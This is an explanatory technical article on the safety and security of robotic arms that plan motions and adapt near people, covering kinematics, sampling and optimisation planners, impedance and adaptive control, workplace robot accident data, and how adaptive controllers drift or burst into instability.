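# Safety and security of robotic arms that plan their motions and adapt near people

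## What is a robotic arm doing when it plans, adapts and works near people?

A robotic arm is a chain of stiff links and motor-driven joints with a gripper or another tool at its free end. Factories have used such arms since the second half of the twentieth century. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical approach, in which engineers design the robot and its workspace together, anticipate variations, and leave as little as possible to chance. Modern arms rely less on this preparation because they can compute their own paths around obstacles and adjust their controllers to loads, contacts and people while moving. Manufacturers now also sell cobots, which are robotic arms meant to work beside people without a fence. Path planning and adaptation can both lead to accidental injuries, and an attacker can exploit both.

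For example, a seven-joint arm might pick a machined part off a bench and hand it to a worker who is walking up to take it. A camera measures where the worker is. Software called a trajectory planner computes a timed, collision-free motion of the joints from the arm's starting position to the handover position. A controller then converts that motion into motor torques.

These stages run at very different speeds. *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-joint Franka Panda arm whose camera reported the position of a moving obstacle 30 times a second. The planner recomputed the motion 20 to 100 times a second, and the torque controller ran 1,000 times a second. The controller therefore issues about 33 torque commands based on the same reported position before the next camera report, and in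 that time a hand moving at one metre per second travels about three centimetres.

### From joint angles to the gripper

The gripper is the arm's end effector, the part that touches the work, but locating the whole arm requires knowing its joint angles. Lynch and Park (2017), in *Modern Robotics*, define a robot's configuration as a specification of the position of every point on the robot. Because the links are rigid, seven joint angles are enough to specify the configuration of a seven-joint arm. The configuration space is the set of all joint-angle combinations the arm can take, and each configuration is a single point in this seven-dimensional space.

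Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's position and orientation from the joint angles, T = FK(q), and for an arm like this one it has exactly one answer. The reverse calculation, inverse kinematics, may have several answers or none. Position and orientation take six numbers to specify and the arm has seven joints, so many different postures can usually hold the part in the same place. The elbow can therefore swing while the gripper stays still. This helps the arm avoid obstacles such as a shelf, but a worker who watches only the gripper can miss the elbow's movement.

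The Jacobian matrix converts joint speeds into the gripper's linear and angular velocity, V = J(q)q̇, and its entries change with the arm's posture. At a singularity, the matrix loses rank and the gripper cannot move in at least one direction, whatever the joints do. The simplest example is a fully stretched arm. *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) describes how some gripper motions would require infinite joint speeds at a singularity.

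The trouble starts well before the arm is straight. Suppose an arm with two 40-centimetre links moves in a flat plane, and its tip is travelling towards its base at 10 centimetres per second. When the elbow is bent at a right angle, it must turn at about 20 degrees per second. When the elbow is five degrees short of straight, the same tip speed requires it to turn at about 330 degrees per second.

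Planners also map obstacles into configuration space, where the bench, the worker and the shelf become forbidden regions. Planning then reduces to moving one point from start to goal without entering those regions, but their boundaries are complicated and high-dimensional, with no simple formula (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*).

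### Three families of planner

Sampling-based planners draw joint-angle combinations at random and test each with a collision checker, without computing the boundaries. A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) keeps the collision-free samples, links neighbours when the straight segment between them is also free, and searches the resulting graph for a route. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows a tree from the arm's current posture. It draws a random sample, finds the nearest point in the tree, takes a step from there towards the sample, and keeps the step if it is collision-free. It repeats this until a branch comes close to the goal or it reaches the limit on attempts.

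A roadmap is useful where the surroundings don't change, because one map serves many tasks, while a tree suits a single query in a scene that has just changed. Gammelli and colleagues note that the guarantee for both is probabilistic: if a route exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the number of samples grows without limit. No fixed number of samples guarantees success, so a planner's failure to find a route does not prove that none exists.

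*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) simulated an arm handing over objects. The arm used RRT-Connect, a variant that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal, and the software checked for collisions with a model of the receiver's hand. Depending on the kind of object and which of four methods was used, 13 to 29 percent of trials produced no feasible motion. In another 2 to 13 percent, the robot touched the hand, although the simulated hand never moved. Each method chose its own pose for the planner to reach, so these figures reflect that choice as much as the search.

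Optimisation-based planners start with a complete motion, often a straight line through configuration space that hits obstacles, and improve it. They minimise a weighted sum of penalties, Σ λᵢcᵢ(τ), where τ is the trajectory, each c scores something such as jerkiness or closeness to an obstacle, and each λ is a weight chosen by an engineer. CHOMP follows the slope of this sum downhill. TrajOpt solves a series of simpler convex problems and checks for collisions between waypoints as well as at them. STOMP tries random variations, so it doesn't need the slope. The resulting motions are smoother than the unprocessed paths from tree-based planners. But Soleymanzadeh and colleagues point out that the search easily settles in a local minimum, a motion that no small change improves, and that the result depends on the initial guess. If clearance is only a penalty in the sum, poorly chosen weights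 can also make the optimum a smoother motion that passes closer to a person.

Replanning in a receding horizon, also known as model predictive control, repeats the optimisation while the arm moves. The planner measures the current state, computes the best sequence of actions over a short period ahead, carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) classifies this method as the online branch of optimisation. The planner of Jia and colleagues looked 50 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead, or 2.5 seconds. It set a hard limit of 2 centimetres from known obstacles. Between 2 and 10 centimetres, it used the arm's spare joint to move the nearest link away from the obstacle while keeping the gripper on its task as far as possible.

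This is the natural choice when a worker keeps walking, because it uses new measurements at every cycle. Its weakness is that it plans only a short way ahead. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that has a feasible move at every step until an obstacle comes within its planning horizon, when it is too late to brake.

### Following the plan and giving way

A plan consists of joint angles and times, whereas motors deliver torques. The equation that connects them is

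M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ,

where this time τ stands for the joint torques, M for the arm's inertia, C for the forces that arise from its own rotation, and g for gravity. A controller can insert the planned motion and read off the torques. The answer will be slightly wrong. Lynch and Park warn that precise masses and inertias may not be available, and that the equation omits friction, elasticity, play in the gears and hysteresis.

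A feedback controller measures the tracking error, the gap between the planned motion and the arm's actual motion, and adds torque in proportion to it to reduce the error. When Jia and colleagues moved from simulation to the real arm, they raised one of the proportional gains, which set how much torque the controller adds for a given error, from 10 to 50 to compensate for errors in the model.

When a controller works only to reduce position error, a high gain makes the arm accurate in free space but forceful against an obstacle, which may be a person's wrist. The controller pushes harder the longer the obstacle holds the arm back. Lynch and Park explain that a robot cannot control motion and force independently in the same direction, so if the robot imposes the motion, the surroundings determine the force.

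Impedance control accepts this and regulates the relation between the two. *Hierarchical Admittance-Impedance Control for Mobile Manipulator Load Transfer* (2026) credits the idea to Hogan, who treated manipulation as the control of an interaction. The arm behaves like a spring and damper:

F = MΔẍ + BΔẋ + KΔx.

Here Δx is the gap between where the gripper should be and where it is, K is the stiffness of the virtual spring, B its damping and M a virtual mass. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) compares this to a rubber band stretched between the gripper and its target. A worker who holds the gripper five centimetres off target feels 15 newtons if the spring's stiffness is 300 newtons per metre and 125 newtons if it is 2,500.

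Admittance control has a similar effect but starts by measuring the force. It then computes how a spring and damper would move under that force and passes the motion to the arm's ordinary motion controller. In *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators*, Gholampour, Slightam and Beaver (2025) regard this method as often easier because it works with off-the-shelf motion controllers.

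*Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties* (2026) calls finding the right impedance for a given task, including the stiffness of the spring, an elusive problem. Part of the reason is that the person holding the robot is also part of the system. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) models that person as a mass, a spring and a damper too, and people change their stiffness whenever they tense a muscle.

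### Why the controller has to change

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters using data gathered while it runs, typically by a rule that adjusts each estimate to reduce an error. The simplest reason to use one is that the arm may have to carry a payload of unknown weight. A soft arm sags under load by mg/K, the weight divided by the stiffness. Gholampour and colleagues had a UR5e arm move a 1.5-kilogram object through six waypoints onto a shelf and varied the stiffness. At the softest setting, 300 newtons per metre, the formula gives a sag of 49 millimetres. They measured 46.8 millimetres, and the arm never reached its next waypoint.

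| Virtual stiffness (N/m) | Compensates for the mass? | Sag (mm) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | no | 46.8 | failed |
| 1,800 | no | 8.1 | failed |
| 2,500 | no | 3.5 | completed |
| 300 | yes | under 3.5 | completed |

The stiffest spring also kept the arm accurate, but it made the arm hardly yield to an outside push. Adaptation kept the arm both soft and accurate, which is the best argument for using adaptation near people.

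The same experiment shows that contact can distort the mass estimate. In the trial at 1,800 newtons per metre, the estimator ran but the controller did not use its result. After the gripper closed on the object, the arm sagged onto the table, and the table's upward push produced a negative mass estimate. The estimate settled at about 1,460 grams only when the object left the table. A force sensor measures the total force, so its reading alone does not separate the object's weight from contact forces.

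A robotic arm also adapts because friction changes as its gears warm up and wear, and because the objects it touches differ in stiffness. Overshooting by a millimetre into foam is harmless, but doing so into a steel fixture produces a large force.

The human partner varies most. For *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 hand-overs between people and used them to predict where a UR5e arm should present an object to someone walking past. They then used people's stated preferences to tune the stiffness, the damping, the look-ahead time and the force at which the gripper lets go. If that force is too low, the robot drops the object early, and if it is too high, the receiver has to tug. Eight participants took the object in 3.2 seconds on average in the moving hand-over, compared with 6.9 seconds when they waited for the robot to deliver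 it. They also rated the moving hand-over more comfortable, at 4.3 against 3.1 out of 5. The participants were all in their twenties and thirties, and Kim and colleagues concede that one set of parameters does not fit every height and walking speed.

### One motion, two causes

Suppose the arm presents the part eight centimetres from where it should and drives it into the worker's wrist. Every position the camera reports is off by eight centimetres, either because a passing trolley knocked the camera bracket or because someone turned it on purpose. In both cases, the arm follows the same plan at the same joint speeds and causes the same bruise.

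The first version is about safety, which means freedom from harm caused by faults, errors and ordinary disturbances. The second is about security, which means protection against harm that someone causes on purpose. *Safe Adaptive Trajectory Tracking Control of Robot for Human-Robot Interaction* defines safety by outcome, requiring that the robot not enter space where people are working or exceed its own joint and workspace limits. In both versions the robot is unsafe by that definition, whatever the cause.

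The remedy depends on whether the bracket was moved by accident or on purpose. A trolley knocks it at a random moment, perhaps once in some years, so an engineer can estimate how often this happens and add a periodic calibration check. An adversary, meaning a person or program that chooses inputs, objects, data or commands to make the arm fail, can move the bracket just as the worker leans in, do it again the next day, and put it back before the check. Failure rates are little help in predicting such deliberate acts, so security analysis starts from a threat model, a statement of what the adversary knows, wants and can touch.

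Accidental sensing errors are a realistic problem. When Zhang and colleagues moved their four hand-over methods from simulation to a real arm with 30 participants, three methods improved, but the fourth's success rate fell from 66.2 to 56.7 percent. They attribute the drop to that method's sensitivity to sensor noise and camera calibration errors.

In the hand-over, an adversary has four points of entry:

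- The surroundings. Someone places or alters an object that the camera will see, and never touches the arm or its software.
- The sensors. The camera, the force sensor or the joint encoders deliver false readings, and planner and controller respond correctly to a scene that does not exist.
- The data. Someone tampers with the recordings from which the software learned. In a system like that of Kim and colleagues this could extend to the preference ratings, which set the arm's stiffness and the force at which it lets go.
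- The controller or its network. An intruder changes the program, its parameters, or the commands on their way to the motors.

Engineers protect people against both kinds of cause by keeping the arm at a distance or limiting its force. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it halts before a person can reach it. The protective distance depends on how fast the arm and the person move and how long the arm takes to stop. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Manufacturers build these limits as safety functions, which are monitored and have a certified reliability.

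Keeping a distance and limiting force both have drawbacks in daily work. Jia and colleagues write that fenceless robots often have coarsely drawn safety zones and interrupt the task whenever someone steps into one. Their own arm, a research system without certified limits, reacted to touch instead. It compared measured with predicted behaviour and registered a collision when the unexplained torque on any joint passed 3 newton-metres, roughly a 6-newton push half a metre from the joint. They acknowledge that a fixed threshold of this kind can raise false alarms. In a hand-over, distance can protect the worker while the arm swings across the bench, but once the worker and the arm are holding the same part, the protection has to come from the limit on force.

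## How can a planned motion hurt someone when nobody is attacking?

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in a federal census of fatal work injuries. Thirty-four involved a stationary robot, and in 32 the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. In 24 of the 41 deaths (59 percent), the worker was involved in maintenance. The census describes the job in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The maintenance share rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second. Part of that rise may reflect better reporting, because the census allowed more room for written descriptions from 2011.

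*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent, installation and preparation for 11 percent, and normal operation for 46 percent. Even the accidents in normal operation involved irregular jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The robot caught or crushed someone in 52 percent of all cases and collided with someone in 36 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to careless approaches or to robots starting suddenly, but they give only a combined figure for these two causes. Layne did not code for unexpected start-up.

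A death in Goseong, South Korea, in September 2026 shows how restarting a robot can kill someone. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) gives the company's account. Two workers entered the cell of a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods, to check a fault. One came out and, believing his colleague had left too, pressed the reset button. The robot crushed the other man, who died during treatment. According to 최's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026), the labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout and tagging, which means locking the power off and labelling the switch so that no one else turns it on. The man who died normally drove a forklift.

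In other accidents, the robot was already running when the worker entered its path. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a US die-cast operator who crossed a safety rail in 1984 to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot crushed him in a spot he had apparently thought was safe. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old who adjusted a sensor in March 2018, watched the robots complete two cycles, and stepped in during the third. The movements of an arm that replans are harder to anticipate because its next cycle may differ from the last two.

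### How much of this is planning?

There is little data on cobot injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, of which 85 percent involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the period, but the researchers lacked the employee counts to calculate a rate. They coded 76 percent of the claims as collaborative. This figure does not measure how many claims involved cobots, because the label covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and the claims begin more than a decade before the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative arms. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts.

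In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents that caused severe injuries in reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

None of these figures shows how many injuries were caused by planning errors. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that robot injuries have no standard classification code and that injury databases lack details of how each incident happened. Layne adds that most of the US deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which typically repeat a stored motion. The share caused by planning errors is therefore unknown. It could be small in the past data and still grow as more arms plan their own motions.

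Two accidents come closer to the subject. In November 2023, a pick-and-place robot at a vegetable packing plant, also in Goseong, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) identifies him as an installation company employee who had come to examine the machine. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) repeats local reports that the robot could not tell him from a box of vegetables, which would make this a failure of perception. In July 2022, a chess-playing arm broke a seven-year-old's finger at a Moscow tournament. According to The Washington Times (2022), the boy quickly moved a piece onto a square that the arm had just cleared, and the arm reached for the new piece and gripped his finger. The reports on these accidents do not describe the software.

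Robot accidents are also rare compared with those on other machines. Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* cites German insurance data for 2018, in which robots were involved in 169 of the 35,732 stationary-machine accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days. The company, which sells cobots, estimates a risk of 0.043 percent per robot per year in 2020. That average includes robots that people seldom approach, so it is a poor guide to the risk during an hour spent handing parts to an arm.

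### Hidden and outdated obstacles

There is so little accident data on planning that the best guide to its failures is how planners work. A planner avoids only the obstacles in its map, and Jia and colleagues note that this map can be wrong because of occlusion, when one object hides another from the camera.

The arm itself often blocks the camera's view. If a camera hangs two metres above a bench and the robot's forearm, 15 centimetres wide, passes halfway between them, it hides a strip of bench 30 centimetres wide, enough to conceal a worker's hand. In a hand-over, the gripper and the part can also hide the receiver's fingers just as they close on the part.

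Planning software has to treat space the camera can't see as either free or occupied. If it counts as free, the planner may send the arm into someone's hand. If it counts as occupied, the space hidden behind the arm itself can block the work, which tempts engineers to keep whatever the camera last saw there. The map is then wrong if someone has since reached into that space. A second camera at another angle shrinks the hidden region, but a worker leaning over the bench can block that view too.

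### Collisions between the checks

Even with a perfect map, a planner can miss a collision if it checks a motion only at separate points, as many do. If the shoulder joint turns by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) between checks, a gripper 80 centimetres away moves four centimetres. The planner can miss an obstacle when a part moves sideways between checks by more than the combined width of the part and the obstacle. At that spacing, it can miss a screwdriver one centimetre thick hitting a two-centimetre finger. A robot forearm 10 centimetres thick is too wide to sweep through a finger undetected, though the planner may miss it clipping one at the edge of its arc.

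When several joints turn together, their effects can add up. No point on the arm moves further than

s = Σ rᵢ|Δqᵢ|,

where Δqᵢ is the turn of joint i between checks and rᵢ is the greatest distance from that joint's axis to any part of the arm or tool beyond it. Suppose the arm clears an obstacle by d₁ at one check and d₂ at the next. To touch it in between, some point would have to travel at least d₁ to reach it and at least d₂ to get away again. If s is smaller than d₁ + d₂, contact is impossible. Otherwise the planner has to add a check in the middle and repeat the test, which takes time.

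Planners that recompute as they go have the same gap. The planner of Jia and colleagues enforces its two-centimetre minimum distance at steps 0.05 seconds apart, and a gripper moving at one metre per second covers five centimetres between steps. It also estimates future distances with a shortcut:

d(qₖ) ≈ d(q) + nᵀJ(q)(qₖ − q).

Here q is the present posture, qₖ is a future one, n is the direction from the obstacle to the nearest point on the link, and J is the Jacobian of that point. The formula extrapolates linearly from the present geometry. Once the arm has turned far enough, a different part of the link may be nearest, so the estimate is least reliable late in the planned motion. Frequent replanning corrects much of this error before the arm reaches that part of the motion.

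### When the arm strays from the plan

The same planner assumes the joints produce the accelerations it commands, but real joints lag and sag. One degree of error at the shoulder displaces a gripper 80 centimetres away by 1.4 centimetres. A one-centimetre camera error in the same direction brings the total to 2.4 centimetres, which exceeds a two-centimetre clearance even though the plan contains no collision.

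A soft controller makes this worse. At the softest setting Gholampour and colleagues measured, the arm sagged 46.8 millimetres, more than twice that clearance. A softer setting reduces the force of a contact but makes contact more likely, unless the planner allows for the extra deviation.

Timing errors can also cause collisions. An arm running 0.2 seconds late on exactly the right path will still miss a fixed shelf, but it may hit a worker it was supposed to pass in front of, because she reaches the crossing point before the arm has left it. Engineers can measure the tracking error under the heaviest load and highest speed and add it to the clearance, or use reachable-set planning, which checks everywhere the arm could be rather than only the planned path.

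### People who move faster than the plan

Now suppose that a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, about a brisk walking pace, and the planner refreshes every 200 milliseconds. If the hand sets off just after a refresh, it travels

1.6 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.32 m

before the planner takes it into account. The arm moves during that time too, and then needs time to brake. If it approaches the hand at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 0.1 seconds.

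| What closes the gap | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Hand, before the next refresh | 0.32 |
| Arm, before the next refresh | 0.10 |
| Hand, while the arm brakes | 0.16 |
| Arm, while it brakes | 0.025 |
| Total | 0.605 |

A gap of 60 centimetres is therefore slightly too small. The calculation also assumes that the new plan is ready at once. If computing it takes the full 200 milliseconds, the arm follows the old plan for another cycle and the required gap grows to just over one metre.

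At the 20 to 100 planning updates per second that Jia and colleagues report, the hand moves between 8 and 1.6 centimetres per update. But it moves 5.3 centimetres between two readings from their camera, so speeding up the planner alone brings little further benefit. Their arm starts to edge away when the hand is between 10 and 2 centimetres from it, and a hand at this speed crosses that zone in 50 milliseconds.

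A planner's slowest update matters more for safety than its average one. Sampling-based planners take a variable time, and they tend to be slowest in crowded scenes, such as when someone has just leaned in. If the arm keeps following its old plan until a new one arrives, it can use up the whole safety distance during a single slow search. A separate monitor that only measures distance and brakes can react sooner because it doesn't have to find a new path.

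Predicting where the person will be can make up for some of the delay. The distance formula of Jia and colleagues has no term for the obstacle's velocity, so each plan is computed as if a moving person stood still for its full 2.5 seconds, and her movement is corrected for only in the next plan. A common alternative is to assume that people keep their current velocity. If a worker is walking past at 1.2 metres per second, her predicted position after half a second is 60 centimetres further on. If she stops to pick up a dropped screw, this prediction is more dangerous than none, because the arm may swing into the space behind her predicted position, where she still is.

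Learned predictors can handle more natural movement, but they depend on what people did in the training recordings. Recordings of hand-overs show people reaching for the object, and may include few who reach past it for a tool. People also react to the arm, so a worker who sees it coming may step aside in the same direction the planner chose to avoid her. Engineers can enlarge the region where the planner assumes the person might be, but if that region covers every route, the arm stops making progress.

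### No way through

An optimiser can also stall at a local minimum although a different route would work. Jia and colleagues soften the conflict between goal and obstacle by multiplying the pull of the goal by

λ = exp(−α(d₂ − d)/(d₂ − d₁)),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d₁ and d₂ are the 2- and 10-centimetre thresholds, and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. With α = 3, the pull falls to 5 percent of its normal strength at two centimetres. The arm hangs back while someone is in the way and resumes when they leave.

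A worker may mistake a stalled arm for one that is switched off. He may walk up to find out what is wrong and move the obstacle that was keeping the arm still, such as a box or his own hand. This resembles the fault-finding in Layne's cases, except that the arm can start without anyone pressing a button.

Sampling-based planners have trouble finding narrow passages. If a passage fills a fraction p of configuration space, the chance that n independent random samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage that restricts each of three joints to a tenth of its range fills one thousandth of the space, and 1,000 samples miss it 37 percent of the time. If it restricts all seven joints that tightly, 1,000 samples find it in only about one search in 10,000. Practical planners use better sampling methods, but a worker leaning towards the bench, or someone deliberately placing an object there, can still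 turn an easy route into a narrow one.

The planner may then run out of time or find a long detour. A detour that is free of collisions according to the map can still surprise people. For example, the arm's elbow may swing round the far side of the bench, where a second worker has her back turned.

### A slow gripper and a fast elbow

Suppose the tip of the flat two-link arm discussed earlier moves towards the base at 10 centimetres per second. When the elbow is bent at a right angle, it moves sideways at 7 centimetres per second. When the arm is five degrees short of straight, near its singularity, the elbow would have to move at 115 centimetres per second. For the same moving mass, that is about 260 times the kinetic energy. A speed limit on the gripper alone would not prevent this fast elbow motion.

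During the burst, the elbow travels about five centimetres in a tenth of a second as its bend grows from 5 to 20 degrees. Someone whose head is next to it gets little warning.

Capping the joint speeds prevents the burst, but the gripper then falls behind its planned motion or leaves the path. Many controllers use a gentler method called damping. The singular value σ measures how much gripper speed the joints can produce in a given direction, and it falls to zero at a singularity. An exact controller asks for a joint speed of v/σ to move the gripper at speed v. A damped one asks for

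vσ/(σ² + λ²),

where λ is now a damping constant. This never exceeds v/(2λ). The gripper reaches only σ²/(σ² + λ²) of the speed requested, which is half when σ equals λ, so the damping adds tracking error that the clearance has to absorb. A planner can avoid the trade by keeping away from nearly straight postures, at the cost of some reach.

### Why stopping can also hurt

The usual response to all these failures is to stop the arm, which works well before contact. After contact, a stopped arm may keep a hand pinned against the bench, because its brakes lock the joints. In the Moscow accident, people took about 15 seconds to free the boy's finger. In 1981, an arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Posch recounts that his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. Opening the safety fence would have cut the power.

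Locking the joints can also lead to further collisions if the object in contact is still moving, as Jia and colleagues point out. For example, a worker stumbling forward would hit a rigid arm. Their controller uses the arm's spare joint to let the touched link give way while the gripper continues its task. But when the gripper has to hold both position and orientation, a seven-joint arm has only one independent motion left. If that motion doesn't move the link away from the person, the arm has to abandon the task. Jia and colleagues accept that a more conservative reaction may suit work with people.

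Braking also acts on whatever the arm is carrying. Stopping a five-kilogram part from one metre per second in 0.05 seconds puts a sideways force of 100 newtons on the grip, about twice the part's weight. The part may slip and hit someone standing clear of the arm. Stopping in 0.2 seconds reduces the force to 25 newtons but lengthens the stopping distance from 2.5 to 10 centimetres. A gripper that holds by suction or an electromagnet may drop the part if the emergency stop also cuts the gripper's power.

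A robotic arm needs a separate stopping sequence for when its tool is touching something. If the arm halts while a drill is still turning or a welding tip is still hot, it holds that tool against the work or the person. It is often safer for the arm to switch off the tool and back out along the path it came in on, provided nobody has put a hand in that path.

An arm can also hurt someone when it restarts after a stop. Its planner computes a path from where the arm halted, and if the map was made before the stop, the map may leave out a person who has come to help. Engineers can require a fresh scan before any motion and place the reset button where the operator can see the whole cell. For anyone who has to go inside, locking the power off is more dependable than either measure.

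## How can a controller that adapts go unstable on its own?

Engineers built some of the first adaptive controllers for aircraft, which respond differently to their controls as speed and altitude change. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the MIT rule, a 1958 method that moved each controller parameter in the direction that reduced the tracking error. The rule could make a system unstable, especially when the parameters changed too long after the error appeared. Theorists then began to design update rules around stability proofs. The standard law for robotic arms, which Slotine and Li published in the 1980s, has a sound proof, but real arms don't satisfy the proof's assumptions.

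### The standard law and what it promises

An arm's equation of motion is complicated in the joint angles but linear in the unknown constants, such as a link's mass or moment of inertia. The torque the arm needs is therefore Yθ, where θ lists the unknown constants and Y is a matrix that the controller can compute from the measured and planned motion. *Cooperative Adaptive Control for Cloud-Based Robotics* (2017) sets out the usual form of the law. It first combines the errors in position and speed into one signal,

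s = (q̇ − q̇_d) + Λ(q − q_d),

where q_d is the planned motion and Λ a positive constant. When s is zero, any remaining position error dies away by itself, so the controller only has to bring s to zero. It applies the torque

τ = Yθ̂ − Ks

and updates its estimates θ̂ by

dθ̂/dt = −ΓYᵀs.

The term Yθ̂ is the torque that would be correct if the estimates were correct, K is an ordinary feedback gain, and Γ sets the speed of adaptation. For example, if the arm sags under the weight of a part, the mass estimate rises until the sag is gone.

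The proof uses a quantity that behaves like stored energy:

V = ½sᵀMs + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃, with θ̃ = θ̂ − θ.

Putting the control torque into the equation of motion gives Mṡ + Cs = Yθ̃ − Ks. The first half of V then changes at the rate sᵀYθ̃ − sᵀKs, because the term in C cancels against the change in M. The update law makes the second half change at the rate −θ̃ᵀYᵀs, which cancels sᵀYθ̃. What remains is

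dV/dt = −sᵀKs.

V never grows, and it falls until s reaches zero. The arm then follows its plan. But θ̃ no longer appears in the result, so V can stop at a positive value with the estimates still wrong. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that theorists deliberately secured stable behaviour first and only then asked when the parameters would converge.

### Wrong estimates that fit the data

Suppose a joint holds a 1.5-kilogram part at the end of a horizontal link 80 centimetres long. The part's weight loads the joint with about 12 newton-metres. The controller estimates the part's mass and a constant offset in the motor torque, whose true value is zero. If it estimates 4 kilograms and an offset of −20 newton-metres, the errors cancel and the link stays where it should. When the link swings down until it hangs vertically, the weight no longer loads the joint, but the false offset remains and pushes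 the gripper sideways with about 25 newtons until the controller corrects it.

Only a varied motion can separate the two parameters. Persistent excitation is the formal requirement that, for some window length T and some α > 0,

∫ YᵀY dt ≥ αI over every window from t to t + T.

A motion is persistently exciting if every combination of parameters noticeably affects the torque in every time window. Swinging the link up and down meets this condition, but holding it still does not. For the Slotine–Li law, *Persistency of excitation for uniform convergence in nonlinear control systems* proves that persistent excitation of the planned motion is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge uniformly, at a rate that does not depend on the starting time. *Three High Performance Global Tracking Composite Adaptive Controllers* (2026) modifies the update law so that informative motion over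 a limited interval is enough. This helps while the parameters stay constant, but an arm that picks up a new part needs new information because its parameters have changed.

In work from 1960, recounted by Annaswamy and Fradkov, Feldbaum argued that a controller of an uncertain system has to probe it and be cautious at the same time. These aims conflict near people. An arm presenting a part should hold still, but extra movements to improve its mass estimate would shake the part in front of the worker's fingers.

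### How small errors accumulate

The update law adds up its inputs and has no term that pulls an estimate back, so sensor noise can make an estimate drift even when the arm is still. Suppose the controller estimates a joint's friction, for which the entry in Y is the measured joint speed. Noise n in that measurement also appears in s, so the product of that entry and s contains n², which is never negative. If the joint responds too slowly to follow the noise, the friction estimate falls at an average rate of γ times the mean of n², where γ is the adaptation gain. Doubling the noise amplitude makes the estimate drift four times as fast.

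Once the estimate is negative, the term Yθ̂ opposes any measured speed, just as a higher feedback gain would. On a rigid joint with instant measurements, this would only add damping. But if the motor responds with a delay T, a joint with inertia J and total speed gain K becomes unstable when KT/J exceeds π/2. For an inertia of 1 kg m² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit on K is about 157 N·m per rad/s. Flexible gears impose a similar limit because the motor and the link no longer move in step. *A Robust Adaptive Robot Controller* (Berghuis, Ortega and Nijmeijer, 1993) addressed this with an update law that is less sensitive to noisy speed measurements and needs no high-gain loops.

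Motor saturation can produce the same growth without any noise. If the controller commands 60 newton-metres and the motor can deliver only 40, the arm lags and the controller keeps raising its mass estimate, as if the part were heavier. When the arm no longer needs the full torque, the inflated estimate can make it overshoot its target.

Stick-slip friction and play in the gears are not linear in a few constants, so no value of θ̂ describes them correctly. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) tries to compensate for these effects with a neural network that adds up to 10 newton-metres to the Slotine–Li torque. The network was trained in simulation, with payloads up to about 1.5 kilograms and friction coefficients up to five times their normal values.

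### Long calm, then a burst

Drift can be invisible for a long time because the tracking error stays small. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, shows how it can end, using a system with one output y and one unknown parameter θ₀:

y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t).

The constant push a is missing from the controller's model. To bring y to a target y₀, the controller applies u = −θ̂y + y₀, which gives

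y(t+1) = (θ₀ − θ̂)y(t) + a + y₀.

With θ₀ = 1.5, y₀ = 1 and a = 0.9, the output settles exactly on target while the estimate settles at 2.4. The wrong estimate makes up for the missing push. The factor multiplying y is now −0.9, so even with the estimate held fixed, a small deviation changes sign at each step and shrinks by only a tenth.

If a is above about 0.955, this balance becomes unstable and the deviations grow. The output then swings widely, in what engineers call a burst, and the swings supply the varied data that were missing during the calm. The estimate falls back towards 1.5, the output settles, and the slow climb begins again.

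Noise alone can also cause bursts, because adaptation feeds it into the controller's coefficients. Åström's simplest model is

dx = −x dt + x dw₁ + dw₂,

where w₁ is noise in a coefficient and w₂ is ordinary noise added from outside. If the intensity of w₁ exceeds 2, the variance of x is infinite, although x spends most of its time near zero. A long quiet test would then say little about the size of the next large error.

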